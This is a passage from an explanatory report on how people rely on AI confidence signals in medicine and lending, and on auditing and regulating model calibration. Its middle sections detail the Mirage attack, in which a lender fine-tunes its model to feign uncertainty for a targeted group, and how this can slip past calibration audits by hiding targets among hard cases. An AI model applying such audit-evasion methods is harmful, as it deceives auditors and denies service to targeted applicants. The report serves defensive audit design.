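People's reliance on a model also varies with how confident they are in their own answer. In an experiment with visual puzzles, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that people adopted the model's answer 81.8% of the time when they were least confident in their own, and 35.9% of the time when they were most confident. The researchers did this analysis after the experiment and did not assign confidence at random, so other differences between the people or puzzles may explain part of the gap.

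### Prediction sets in place of single answers

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 450 people. Participants identified objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, emotions in Reddit comments, or types of names in Wikipedia sentences. One group had no help, another saw the model's three most likely answers, and a third saw a conformal prediction set, a list of answers that was longer when the model was less certain. The researchers matched how often the two kinds of list contained the correct answer.

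In all three tasks, people who saw conformal sets were more accurate than those who saw three answers. For emotions, people with conformal sets were right 59.1% of the time and those with three answers 55.4%, but the model's first choice was right 67.2% of the time. The model alone also did better than people at classifying names, while people with either kind of list did better than the model on photographs.

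Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, got less favourable results with 600 people and a much longer list of possible labels. On ordinary photographs, people who saw prediction sets were less accurate than people who saw the model's most likely answers with a confidence figure for each. Prediction sets helped more when the researchers distorted the photographs with effects such as blur, snow or frost, which made the model less accurate.

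The size of the sets may explain much of the disagreement. In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, people chose from 10 or 20 labels, and the average set had between 1.7 and 2.5 labels. In the data used by Zhang and colleagues, 1,179 of 25,000 ordinary photographs had sets of more than 100 labels. A doctor choosing between a few diseases is closer to the situation in the Cresswell trial.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the best way to use a prediction set is not fully defined. A doctor who is given even a short set, such as flu and pneumonia, still does not know how likely pneumonia is, so she cannot weigh the cost of an X-ray against the danger of missing pneumonia.

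In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared ways for a language model to explain its advice to radiologists. According to *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, step-by-step reasoning worked best, while a list of alternative diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Such a list resembles a prediction set but has no coverage guarantee.

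Prediction sets may also help with some groups of cases more than others. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, measured this in randomised trials as

Δ = max (δ_a − δ_b)

where δ_a is the rise in people's accuracy on group a when they see prediction sets, and the maximum is over all pairs of groups. If accuracy rises by 10 points for one group and 2 for another, Δ is 8. Calibrating each group separately, so that all have the same coverage, made the gap wider. The harder group needs larger sets to reach the same coverage, and people do worse with larger sets.

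Cresswell and colleagues recommend equal set sizes instead. A hospital that followed this advice would have to accept lower coverage for the harder group. That may be worthwhile if doctors make better decisions overall, but the hospital would need to test this with its own doctors.

### Doubt expressed in words

Language models usually express confidence through their wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 301 people read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. When the models gave their ordinary explanations, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an area under the curve of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal probabilities.

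The researchers then changed the wording to "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied the length of the explanations. People's confidence followed the wording closely. It also rose with length, although longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers next selected the responses in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. People were better at judging the model's reliability in these cases, but their own answers were no more accurate. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. A warning that the model is uncertain could be more useful to a doctor who can order another test.

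Expressing doubt about right and wrong answers alike is less useful. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes an experiment in which hedging made people accept fewer answers without improving their accuracy, which is like moving from the second row of the table above to the first. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites a more encouraging result, in which first-person wording such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced overreliance on wrong answers. A provider would also need to know how often such wording makes people reject right answers.

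### Physicians given wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice despite evidence against it. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

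Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025 with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using language models and evaluating their output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. One group received correct advice, and the other received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted the advice.

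The average score for diagnostic reasoning was 84.9% with correct advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the flawed advice affected only the three cases with errors, the difference on those cases was about 28 points. Part of the difference may be the loss of useful help, because the comparison group had correct advice rather than no advice. However, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong advice reduced accuracy below its level without AI.

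*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial with a similar design, in which 72 physicians saw advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw a warning that gave the model's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. The physicians who saw the warning scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

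This trial provides some of the best evidence that showing people a model's uncertainty can improve medical decisions, but it cannot separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the case ratings. Other language models may also detect errors inserted by researchers more easily than errors that several models share.

Signs that make advice look reliable can lead people to rely on it when it is wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions alone and then with a language model that cited medical sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians also judged whether the cited sources supported the model's answer.

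| | No source seemed to support the model | At least one source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong physicians who adopted the model's right answer | 34.0% (17 of 50) | 76.9% (93 of 121) |
| Right physicians who rejected the model's wrong answer | 92.0% (23 of 25) | 34.8% (8 of 23) |

The researchers did not assign support at random, and physicians who already found an answer convincing may have read the sources more generously. The bottom row also includes only 48 decisions. Still, the pattern suggests that apparent evidence for a wrong answer can be dangerous.

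### Testing the argument from human review

Having a person review a model's uncertain decisions makes the system safe only if the model sends the right cases and the reviewer has enough time, has independent information, and is willing to disagree. Institutions often defend a model by pointing to this kind of review, but there is evidence against each of these assumptions.

Some models are too confident in their wrong answers to flag them for review, as Llama was in the medical test with the correct answer removed. When a model does flag its hardest cases, people may find them hard too. In the first trial by Cresswell and colleagues, people working without help were less accurate on examples with larger prediction sets. Markers in Texas also agreed with each other less on answers that were difficult for the grading engine.

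Reviewers may not have the time or information to check the model. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to a model more when its advice is harder to verify. The physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case on average, and the flawed advice still lowered their scores. A busy clinic may not allow that much time, and an attacker who floods the review queue would leave reviewers even less.

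The case for human review is strongest for altered images. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that a person may be the most robust defence against evasion attacks, since the changes do not fool people. A radiologist therefore gets independent information by reading an altered scan herself, whereas a loan officer who sees a false income on a form would have to check it with the employer.

Evidence on whether people will disagree with a model is mixed. Physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues wrote down their own answers before seeing the model's, yet gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the model was wrong. People may not notice when this happens. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a study of 185 medical students, 65 became more accurate after using AI and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than students whose accuracy stayed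 the same did.

Pathologists did much better in a randomised crossover trial, in which the same doctors worked both with and without AI. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and that adopting its error did harm in 12 of those. This shows that wrong advice causes little harm overall when a model is rarely wrong. The pathologists did not necessarily resist the other 90% of the errors, because some of them might have misread those slides even without AI.

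Physicians can also reject too much good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested 50 physicians, some with access to GPT-4 and some without. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The review *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses, but physicians and AI together did not clearly outperform AI alone.

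These weaknesses combine in the loan example. The model gets 172 of 1,000 applications wrong and passes 400 to loan officers, including 112 of the errors. If the officers have enough information to recognise 80% of those errors, and overrule the model in 65% of the cases they recognise, they correct 58. If they also wrongly overrule the model in 5% of the 288 cases it had right, they add 14 errors. Review then reduces the total from 172 to 128, or by about a quarter.

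### When the displayed confidence is false

An attack or poor calibration can make a wrong answer look certain. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested how 200 people respond to false confidence figures. The participants watched coloured dots, saw a simulated AI's claim about which colour had the most dots, and judged whether the claim was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning what the AI's confidence figure meant. They found out after each of 50 rounds whether they had judged correctly.

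| Displayed confidence | Accuracy, first 10 rounds | Accuracy, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, with higher confidence for wrong answers | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for confidence that was consistently too high or too low. Reversed confidence, which resembles the effect of the maximum miscalibration attack, was much harder to correct for, and 44% of the people shown it failed to reach 60% accuracy in the last 20 rounds.

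Li and Steyvers describe the learning with the formula

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

where c is the displayed confidence, v is the chance a person gives the AI of being right, b is her general trust and w is her sensitivity to the figure. After each round, she adjusts b and w according to how far v was from the result. At the start, the average values were b = 0.60 and w = 0.69. With these values, a displayed confidence of 50% makes her think the AI has a 65% chance of being right, and 90% makes her think 89%. In the reversed group, successful learners ended with an average w of −2.15, so they trusted the AI less when it seemed more certain. For the others, w was almost zero, which means that they had more or less stopped using the figure.

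Real reviewers would find this harder to learn. A loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower defaults. An attacker could also falsify the confidence for only one application in 1,000, which would leave officers no general pattern to learn. The attacker could also wait until the officers trust the scores.

False confidence may also affect people's later decisions. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgement followed the AI's confidence and stayed high after the AI was removed. Immediate feedback reduced the effect but did not remove it.

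Explanations can be false too. VentureBeat describes a 2019 experiment in which Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani deliberately built an untrustworthy model for bail decisions, based on what law students said would make them distrust one. Explanations that hid the model's use of race and gender increased trust in it by up to 9.8 times. A reviewer who asks a model to justify a suspicious decision may therefore be wrongly reassured.

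### From experiments to daily work

Most of these experiments were short, and the participants knew that no patient or borrower would suffer from a mistake. The dot experiment took about nine minutes and paid a fixed $1.25 plus one cent for each correct answer. Even the trials with physicians mostly used written cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence comes from such cases, not from consultations in which the doctor is still gathering information.

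Real consequences might make physicians check advice more carefully, but a heavy workload could make them check it less. Volunteers may also be more interested in AI than their colleagues are. The trials therefore show that these mistakes can happen, but not how often they happen in a particular hospital.

The rate of wrong advice also varied, from half of the cases for one group in Pakistan to 30% of the later mammograms and 2.3% of the pathology readings. Physicians may become suspicious when errors are frequent and careless after a long run of correct advice. Harm depends on how often the model is wrong and how often its wrong advice misleads the physician. A model that is wrong in 50 of 100 cases and misleads a doctor in 30% of those 50 causes 15 errors, while one that is wrong in two cases and misleads her in half of them causes one.

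A hospital could run a trial on past cases with known diagnoses. It could randomly show or hide the model's confidence score, include some wrong advice with high confidence scores, and give doctors the time they would have on a normal shift. It should report how often doctors followed right advice and how often they rejected wrong advice, because their average accuracy could improve even if they became more likely to follow wrong advice.

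## Outside audits and legal duties

An outsider can partly check whether a model's uncertainty is real by comparing its confidence with known outcomes. Researchers showed that a lender could fake uncertainty to turn away chosen applicants, then designed an audit that makes this comparison without revealing the lender's model. Neither the EU's AI Act nor US guidance for banks and medical devices requires such an audit. The AI Act sets binding rules on accuracy and security, but they will not apply to lending and grading until December 2027, or to medical devices until August 2028.

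### A lender that makes its own model unsure

*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called Mirage, in which the attacker is the institution that owns the model. A lender that openly refused a certain group could face a discrimination case. Mirage makes the model unsure about people in that group, so the lender can send them to a slow review or demand extra documents until many give up. A regulator who counted refusals would find fewer than if the lender had refused the group openly.

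The lender starts with an honestly trained and calibrated model and trains it a little further. For most applicants, this extra training rewards correct predictions as usual. For the targeted ones, it pulls the model's probabilities towards

t(right answer) = e + (1 − e) / C

t(each wrong answer) = (1 − e) / C

where C is the number of possible answers and e sets how far the right answer stays ahead. With two answers and e = 0.2, the right answer gets 0.2 + 0.8/2 = 0.6 and the wrong one gets 0.4. If the model matches these targets and the lender abstains below a confidence of 0.7, it turns away every targeted applicant, including those who would certainly have repaid.

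The small lead for the right answer keeps accuracy high. Without it (e = 0), accuracy for the targeted applicants in one lending dataset fell from 93.6% to 51.3%. Rabanser and colleagues consider that version easy to detect from accuracy, but overall accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, so an auditor would have to check accuracy for that group separately.

The table shows the results for e between 0.10 and 0.20. The last column is the gap between confidence and accuracy for predictions at the attack's target confidence level.

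| Task | Target | Share of cases | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after | Gap at targeted confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment (Credit) | Under 35, credit score below 600, home improvement loan | 2.16% | 91.71% | 91.78% | 0.0094 | 0.0292 | 0.1135 |
| Income above $50,000 (Adult) | Married people in professional jobs | 8.39% | 85.02% | 84.93% | 0.0109 | 0.0234 | 0.0916 |
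| Age from a photograph (UTKFace) | White men | 22.92% | 56.91% | 56.98% | 0.0671 | 0.1728 | 0.3287 |
| Type of object (CIFAR-100) | Willow trees | 1.00% | 83.98% | 83.92% | 0.0662 | 0.1821 | 0.5845 |

Accuracy hardly changed in any of the four tasks, so an audit of accuracy alone would have missed the attack. The origin of the lending data is unclear because the paper cites a well-known German dataset with 1,000 records, while the test used 9,000 records and included credit scores.

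### How a small group disappears in an average

The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy by the number of people affected. Suppose a lender targets 20 of 1,000 applicants, and its model is right for 94% of them but reports a confidence of 0.60. That gap of 0.34 adds only 0.02 × 0.34 = 0.0068 to the ECE. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an auditor might tolerate an ECE of 0.01 to 0.03, because no real model is perfectly calibrated. The attacked lending model, with an ECE of 0.0292, would pass at the upper end of that range.

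In these experiments, the ECE rose by more than the targeted cases can explain. Changing the confidence of 1% of the pictures can move the ECE by at most 0.02, yet lowering the model's confidence on willow trees raised it by 0.116. Unless one of the reported figures is wrong, the extra training must have changed the model's confidence on other pictures too. In the lending data, the target group should have added about 0.007, but the ECE rose by 0.020. A more careful attacker might avoid this side effect and be harder to detect from the ECE.

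The proposed audit, which gives the paper its name, therefore sorts predictions into groups of similar confidence and checks each group separately. A model fails if the gap in any group exceeds a published tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.05, the attacked lending model would fail because its gap at the targeted confidence was 0.1135.

That gap is smaller than 0.34 because the model can give the same confidence to applicants whose outcomes really are hard to predict. If the 20 targeted applicants share a confidence group with 40 honest cases, where 60% of predictions are right, the gap for all 60 is 20 × 0.34/60 = 0.113. If they share it with 180 honest cases, the gap is only 0.034, about the typical chance error for a group of 200. A lender could therefore hide its targets among applicants whose outcomes are hard to predict.

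An auditor who examined the 20 people separately would see the full gap of 0.34, about three times the typical chance error for such a small group. But she would have to know which people to examine. In the lending experiment, the target group was defined by age, credit score and loan purpose. Ten yes-or-no characteristics, taken three at a time, define 960 possible groups, and a gap this large could well appear in one of them by chance. She could check a suspicious result on new cases.

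The lender can also weaken the attack, which makes it harder to detect. Raising e to 0.5 reduced the gap at the targeted confidence from 0.1135 to 0.0728. If the model chooses between two answers, its confidence for the targeted applicants would then be 0.75. A lender with a threshold of 0.7 would no longer turn them away, but one with a threshold of 0.8 would, so a stricter abstention rule leaves more room for this attack even though it looks more cautious.

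### Auditing a model that stays secret

A lender may refuse to give an auditor its model because competitors could copy it or applicants could learn to game it. But if the lender sends only a list of confidence figures, it could make them up. A zero-knowledge proof addresses both problems by showing the auditor that a statement about hidden information is true without revealing anything else about that information.

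The audit has four steps:

1. The lender commits to one model, which means that it cannot switch to another during the audit without being caught.
2. The auditor supplies reference cases with known outcomes.
3. The lender runs the model on each case and proves that the committed model produced the probabilities.
4. The lender proves that it sorted the cases and calculated the gaps correctly, and the proof reveals only whether every gap was within the tolerance.

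The commitment works through secret tags. For each hidden number x, the lender holds a tag M, while the auditor holds two secret numbers, K and D, such that

M = K + D × x

Suppose K is 7, D is 5 and x is 3, so the tag is 22. To pretend x was 4, a lender would need a tag of 27, which it can't calculate without knowing D. Real systems use numbers far too large to guess. They also let the two sides add and multiply hidden values while keeping the tags valid, which is enough to run a whole model.

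The calibration check is needed even if the lender proves that it ran its model correctly. Rabanser and colleagues prove that someone can alter a common type of neural network so that its confidence changes only for inputs within chosen limits, such as ages 25 to 35. The altered network is still a valid model, so the lender could honestly prove that it ran that network correctly. Proving that the lender trained the model honestly would be more direct, but existing methods are practical only for simple models.

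For the lending model, each proof took 0.42 seconds on a laptop and 2.79 megabytes of communication, so the 9,000 reference cases would take about an hour. For the face model, each proof would take an estimated 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes, or 18 days and six terabytes for all 4,741 photographs. Computing time and data transfer should therefore not prevent audits of ordinary credit models, but they could prevent audits of medical imaging models. An auditor could use fewer images or spread the work over many computers.

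The audit covers only the model that the lender committed to. A lender could pass the audit with one model and use another for real applicants, unless it proved that each live decision came from the audited model. Proving this seems feasible at 0.42 seconds per decision. These proofs would still not expose a lender that entered false data about an applicant or used a rule outside the model to set applications aside.

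### Missing outcomes, intent and genuine ignorance

The audit can detect Mirage only if the reference data include enough of the targeted people. When Rabanser and colleagues removed more of these people, detection became less reliable. If the lender chooses the reference data, it can leave these people out.

An honest auditor may not have the data either. This is the selective labels problem again, but here the lender causes it deliberately by turning away the targeted applicants. The auditor could use loans made before the attack or by another lender, though those borrowers may differ. The auditor could also require the lender to approve a small random sample of the people it would otherwise set aside.

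Sparse data or distribution shift can leave a model badly calibrated for rare groups, so a failed audit does not prove intent. Rabanser and colleagues recommend treating a failure as a reason to investigate further. An investigator could compare the model with its earlier versions. If confidence fell for one narrow group after an update while accuracy stayed the same, the investigator should examine what the extra training rewarded.

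A model can pass the audit even if its uncertainty is not real. Suppose 60% of a targeted group would repay, and the lender gives everyone in the group a repayment probability of 0.60. The model is perfectly calibrated for the group, but if the lender's approval threshold is 0.7, it rejects all of them. The model's accuracy might fall from 94% to 60%, which the lender could blame on thin credit files.

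To detect this, the auditor could train her own model on the same records. If her model predicts repayment correctly for 90% of the group, the information was available and the lender's model did not use it. If her model does no better than the lender's, the data probably contain too little information, although the lender could also have withheld useful records. This test is more demanding than the zero-knowledge audit because the auditor needs access to the training data.

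### The order of a full assessment

Calibration is only one part of an assessment. A hospital, school or lender could work through the following steps, in an order that prevents a hidden fault in one step from spoiling the results of the next:

1. Define the intended use, including who is affected and what happens when the model abstains. If abstention sends a patient for another test, it may cost an hour. If it stops a loan, it amounts to a refusal.
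2. Trace the data. The institution should know who collected and labelled each record, who can change it, and whose outcomes are missing. This has to come before calibration, because anyone who can alter the calibration records can falsify the result.
3. Measure calibration by group, on cases that the supplier has never seen. If accuracy is around 90%, estimating it to within five percentage points takes about 140 cases per group. The institution should also check that errors are concentrated among low-confidence answers.
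4. Test for distribution shift with data from other sites, periods and equipment. The second sepsis model, for example, needed a different alert threshold at each site.
5. Retrain the model with different seeds and data samples, and count the decisions that change. A supplier that refuses to share its training procedure makes this impossible, so the buyer should ask for it before signing.
6. Hire someone to attack the model who knows its defences. The tests should include attacks that change only confidence, and they should assume the access that a real applicant, employee or supplier would have.
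7. Measure the load on reviewers. The institution should time real reviews, simulate a doubled queue, and include some confident wrong advice to see whether staff reject it.
8. Monitor the model in use by tracking abstentions for each group and checking a random sample of confident decisions. A lender could apply Mirage the day after an audit, so any update to the model should trigger a new calibration test.

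Some results will require the institution to repeat an earlier step. For example, if the attack tests lead engineers to use adversarial training, the model will probably become less confident. The engineers would then have to measure calibration again and count how many more cases go to reviewers.

A small clinic would not have the resources to do all of this. It could ask the supplier for evidence on retraining and attacks, and spend its own time on local calibration, reviewers and monitoring, which depend most on its patients and staff.

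### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act is a binding EU regulation that reserves its strictest duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and which metrics were used. The provider must also take suitable steps against data poisoning, altered inputs and other attacks specific to AI.

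Article 15 does not require a provider to measure calibration or to report confidence for individual cases. A provider could decide that calibration is part of an appropriate level of accuracy, and a future technical standard might specify this. But a provider that states "91.8% accurate" would apparently meet the duty to declare accuracy, even if it had used Mirage.

The security duty does not fit Mirage well either, because it concerns attempts by unauthorised third parties to exploit a system, and a lender that alters its own model is not a third party. Discrimination law might still apply, but someone would first have to discover what the lender had done.

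The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties, which had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. The reasons it gives include delays in preparing technical standards and appointing national authorities. There are now two dates:

| Sector | Date | Systems covered |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 2 December 2027 | Systems that decide admissions or evaluate students' work |
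| Finance | 2 December 2027 | Systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but not those that detect fraud |
| Medicine | 2 August 2028 | Medical devices whose safety an outside body must assess |

The National Law Review also places education and credit assessment under the 2027 date. Medicine is more complicated because the AI Act lists emergency patient triage among the stand-alone uses with the earlier date, so a hospital should ask how the supplier classifies each product. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the European Commission's guidelines on classification were still a draft in July 2026.

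Older systems may escape the duties for longer. A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model under the old rules as long as the design does not change significantly. The law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, also describes this exemption. It is hard to say when retraining would count as a significant design change. Retraining could change a lender's decisions for many applicants even if the type of model and the inputs stay the same.

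The medical rules could change further. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equivalent protection, and it can limit some AI Act duties, including those in Article 15, for products covered by that law. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would also amend the list of product laws on which the AI Act's medical duties depend.

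### Who checks compliance in Europe

The provider of a credit or grading system generally checks its own compliance before putting the system into use. Among the stand-alone high-risk uses, the 2026 regulation provides for outside assessment only of biometric systems, such as face recognition. National authorities can investigate later, but a lender that wanted to use Mirage would not have to show its model to an independent assessor first.

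Many medical devices need approval from an outside body, which will also check whether they meet the AI Act's requirements. A manufacturer can avoid outside approval by following official standards if the relevant device law allows it. An outside body could ask for calibration results by patient group, but Article 15 sets no specific figure for it to enforce.

The 2026 regulation also makes it easier to test calibration by ethnicity or disability, which requires sensitive personal data whose use EU privacy law restricts. Providers of high-risk systems may now use such data to detect and correct bias if other data would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data and delete them afterwards. An auditor who finds that a provider never tested an ethnic group separately should therefore not accept privacy law as a complete excuse.

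Under another change, a product that meets the conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a general law on the security of software and connected devices, counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. This saves a supplier from proving the same thing twice. But a legitimate applicant may still be able to fool a model that is well protected against intruders by submitting an altered document, so a buyer should still ask for attack tests.

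### US guidance for banks

On 17 April 2026, US bank regulators replaced the guidance on model risk that banks had followed since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It states that supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act if poor model management breaks a law or makes a bank's practices unsafe.

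The guidance recommends much of what a good assessment needs. A bank should compare a model's outputs with real outcomes, watch for changes in its customers or markets, and have independent experts challenge the model. It should consider whether several models depend on the same data or assumptions, which matters if many of them come from one supplier. The bank should also test the performance of models it buys, even if the supplier keeps the code secret.

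A bank that followed the guidance carefully might find poor calibration, because comparing predicted and actual default rates would reveal it. But the guidance does not set a measure of calibration, require results by group or tell banks to estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. The 2011 version had at least mentioned confidence intervals as one way to quantify a model's uncertainty. Independent challenge would help against a dishonest employee, but probably not if the bank's management had ordered the manipulation.

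The new guidance also excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. If a bank uses a language model to read payslips, the guidance therefore does not cover the risk of prompt injection, although the bank is still expected to choose suitable controls. KPMG reports that the regulators plan to ask for information on such models. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the regulators also withdrew a 1997 document on how examiners should review credit-scoring models.

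The old guidance was not law either, so replacing it may change practice less than it seems. Large banks already have teams that test models and a financial reason to keep them. The change matters more for outsiders, who can no longer cite a departure from the guidance as grounds for a supervisor to criticize a bank.

### US medical devices and the NIST taxonomy

US law requires makers of medical devices that can connect to the internet to plan for security flaws and fix them after sale. The law covers software security in general, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance specifically on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. The draft recommended that manufacturers report performance for different groups of patients, with confidence intervals, and consider threats such as data poisoning and evasion. FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers, although a company that ignores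 it may face more questions during review.

A confidence interval in such a report describes uncertainty about average performance. For example, a manufacturer might report that its device detects 90% of tumours, with an interval from 87% to 93%. A radiologist cannot infer from this how likely the device is to be right about a particular scan. She needs a calibrated confidence figure for each scan, and evidence that the figure is accurate for patients like hers.

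The US standards agency NIST publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which it updated in March 2025. It classifies attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. It covers evasion, poisoning, privacy attacks and prompt injection, and describes possible defences. An institution can use it as a checklist when it hires someone to test a model by attacking it. The taxonomy is voluntary and does not set a test that a model must pass.

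Forced abstention fits the taxonomy fairly well as an attack on availability, because it keeps people from getting timely service. Mirage fits less well, because the system's owner is the attacker and the applicants are the victims. An assessor who worked only from the taxonomy might therefore fail to test for Mirage.

The table compares these rules and documents.

| Rule or document | Binding? | Attacks | Measurement of uncertainty |
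|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, from the 2027 and 2028 dates | Requires protection against outsiders | Requires a statement of accuracy, not calibration |
| US law on connected medical devices | Yes | Requires a plan for security flaws | None |
| FDA draft guidance, 2025 | No | Recommends considering attacks on AI | Recommends confidence intervals for performance |
| US bank guidance, 2026 | No | No specific tests | Recommends comparing outputs with outcomes |
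| NIST taxonomy, 2025 | No | Describes attacks and defences | None |

The US documents for banks and medical devices do not cover school grading, so neither would apply to the engine that marks Texas tests. Texas still published agreement rates for low-confidence answers, which Article 15 would not specifically require a European exam board to do.

A buyer can fill some of these gaps by contract. The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its models and other components, except for most free, open-source ones. The agreement must cover the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. A bank that builds a credit system around a bought model could use this agreement to demand calibration results by group, the training procedure and notice of every update. If the supplier refused to reveal the model,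 the bank could ask for a zero-knowledge proof instead.
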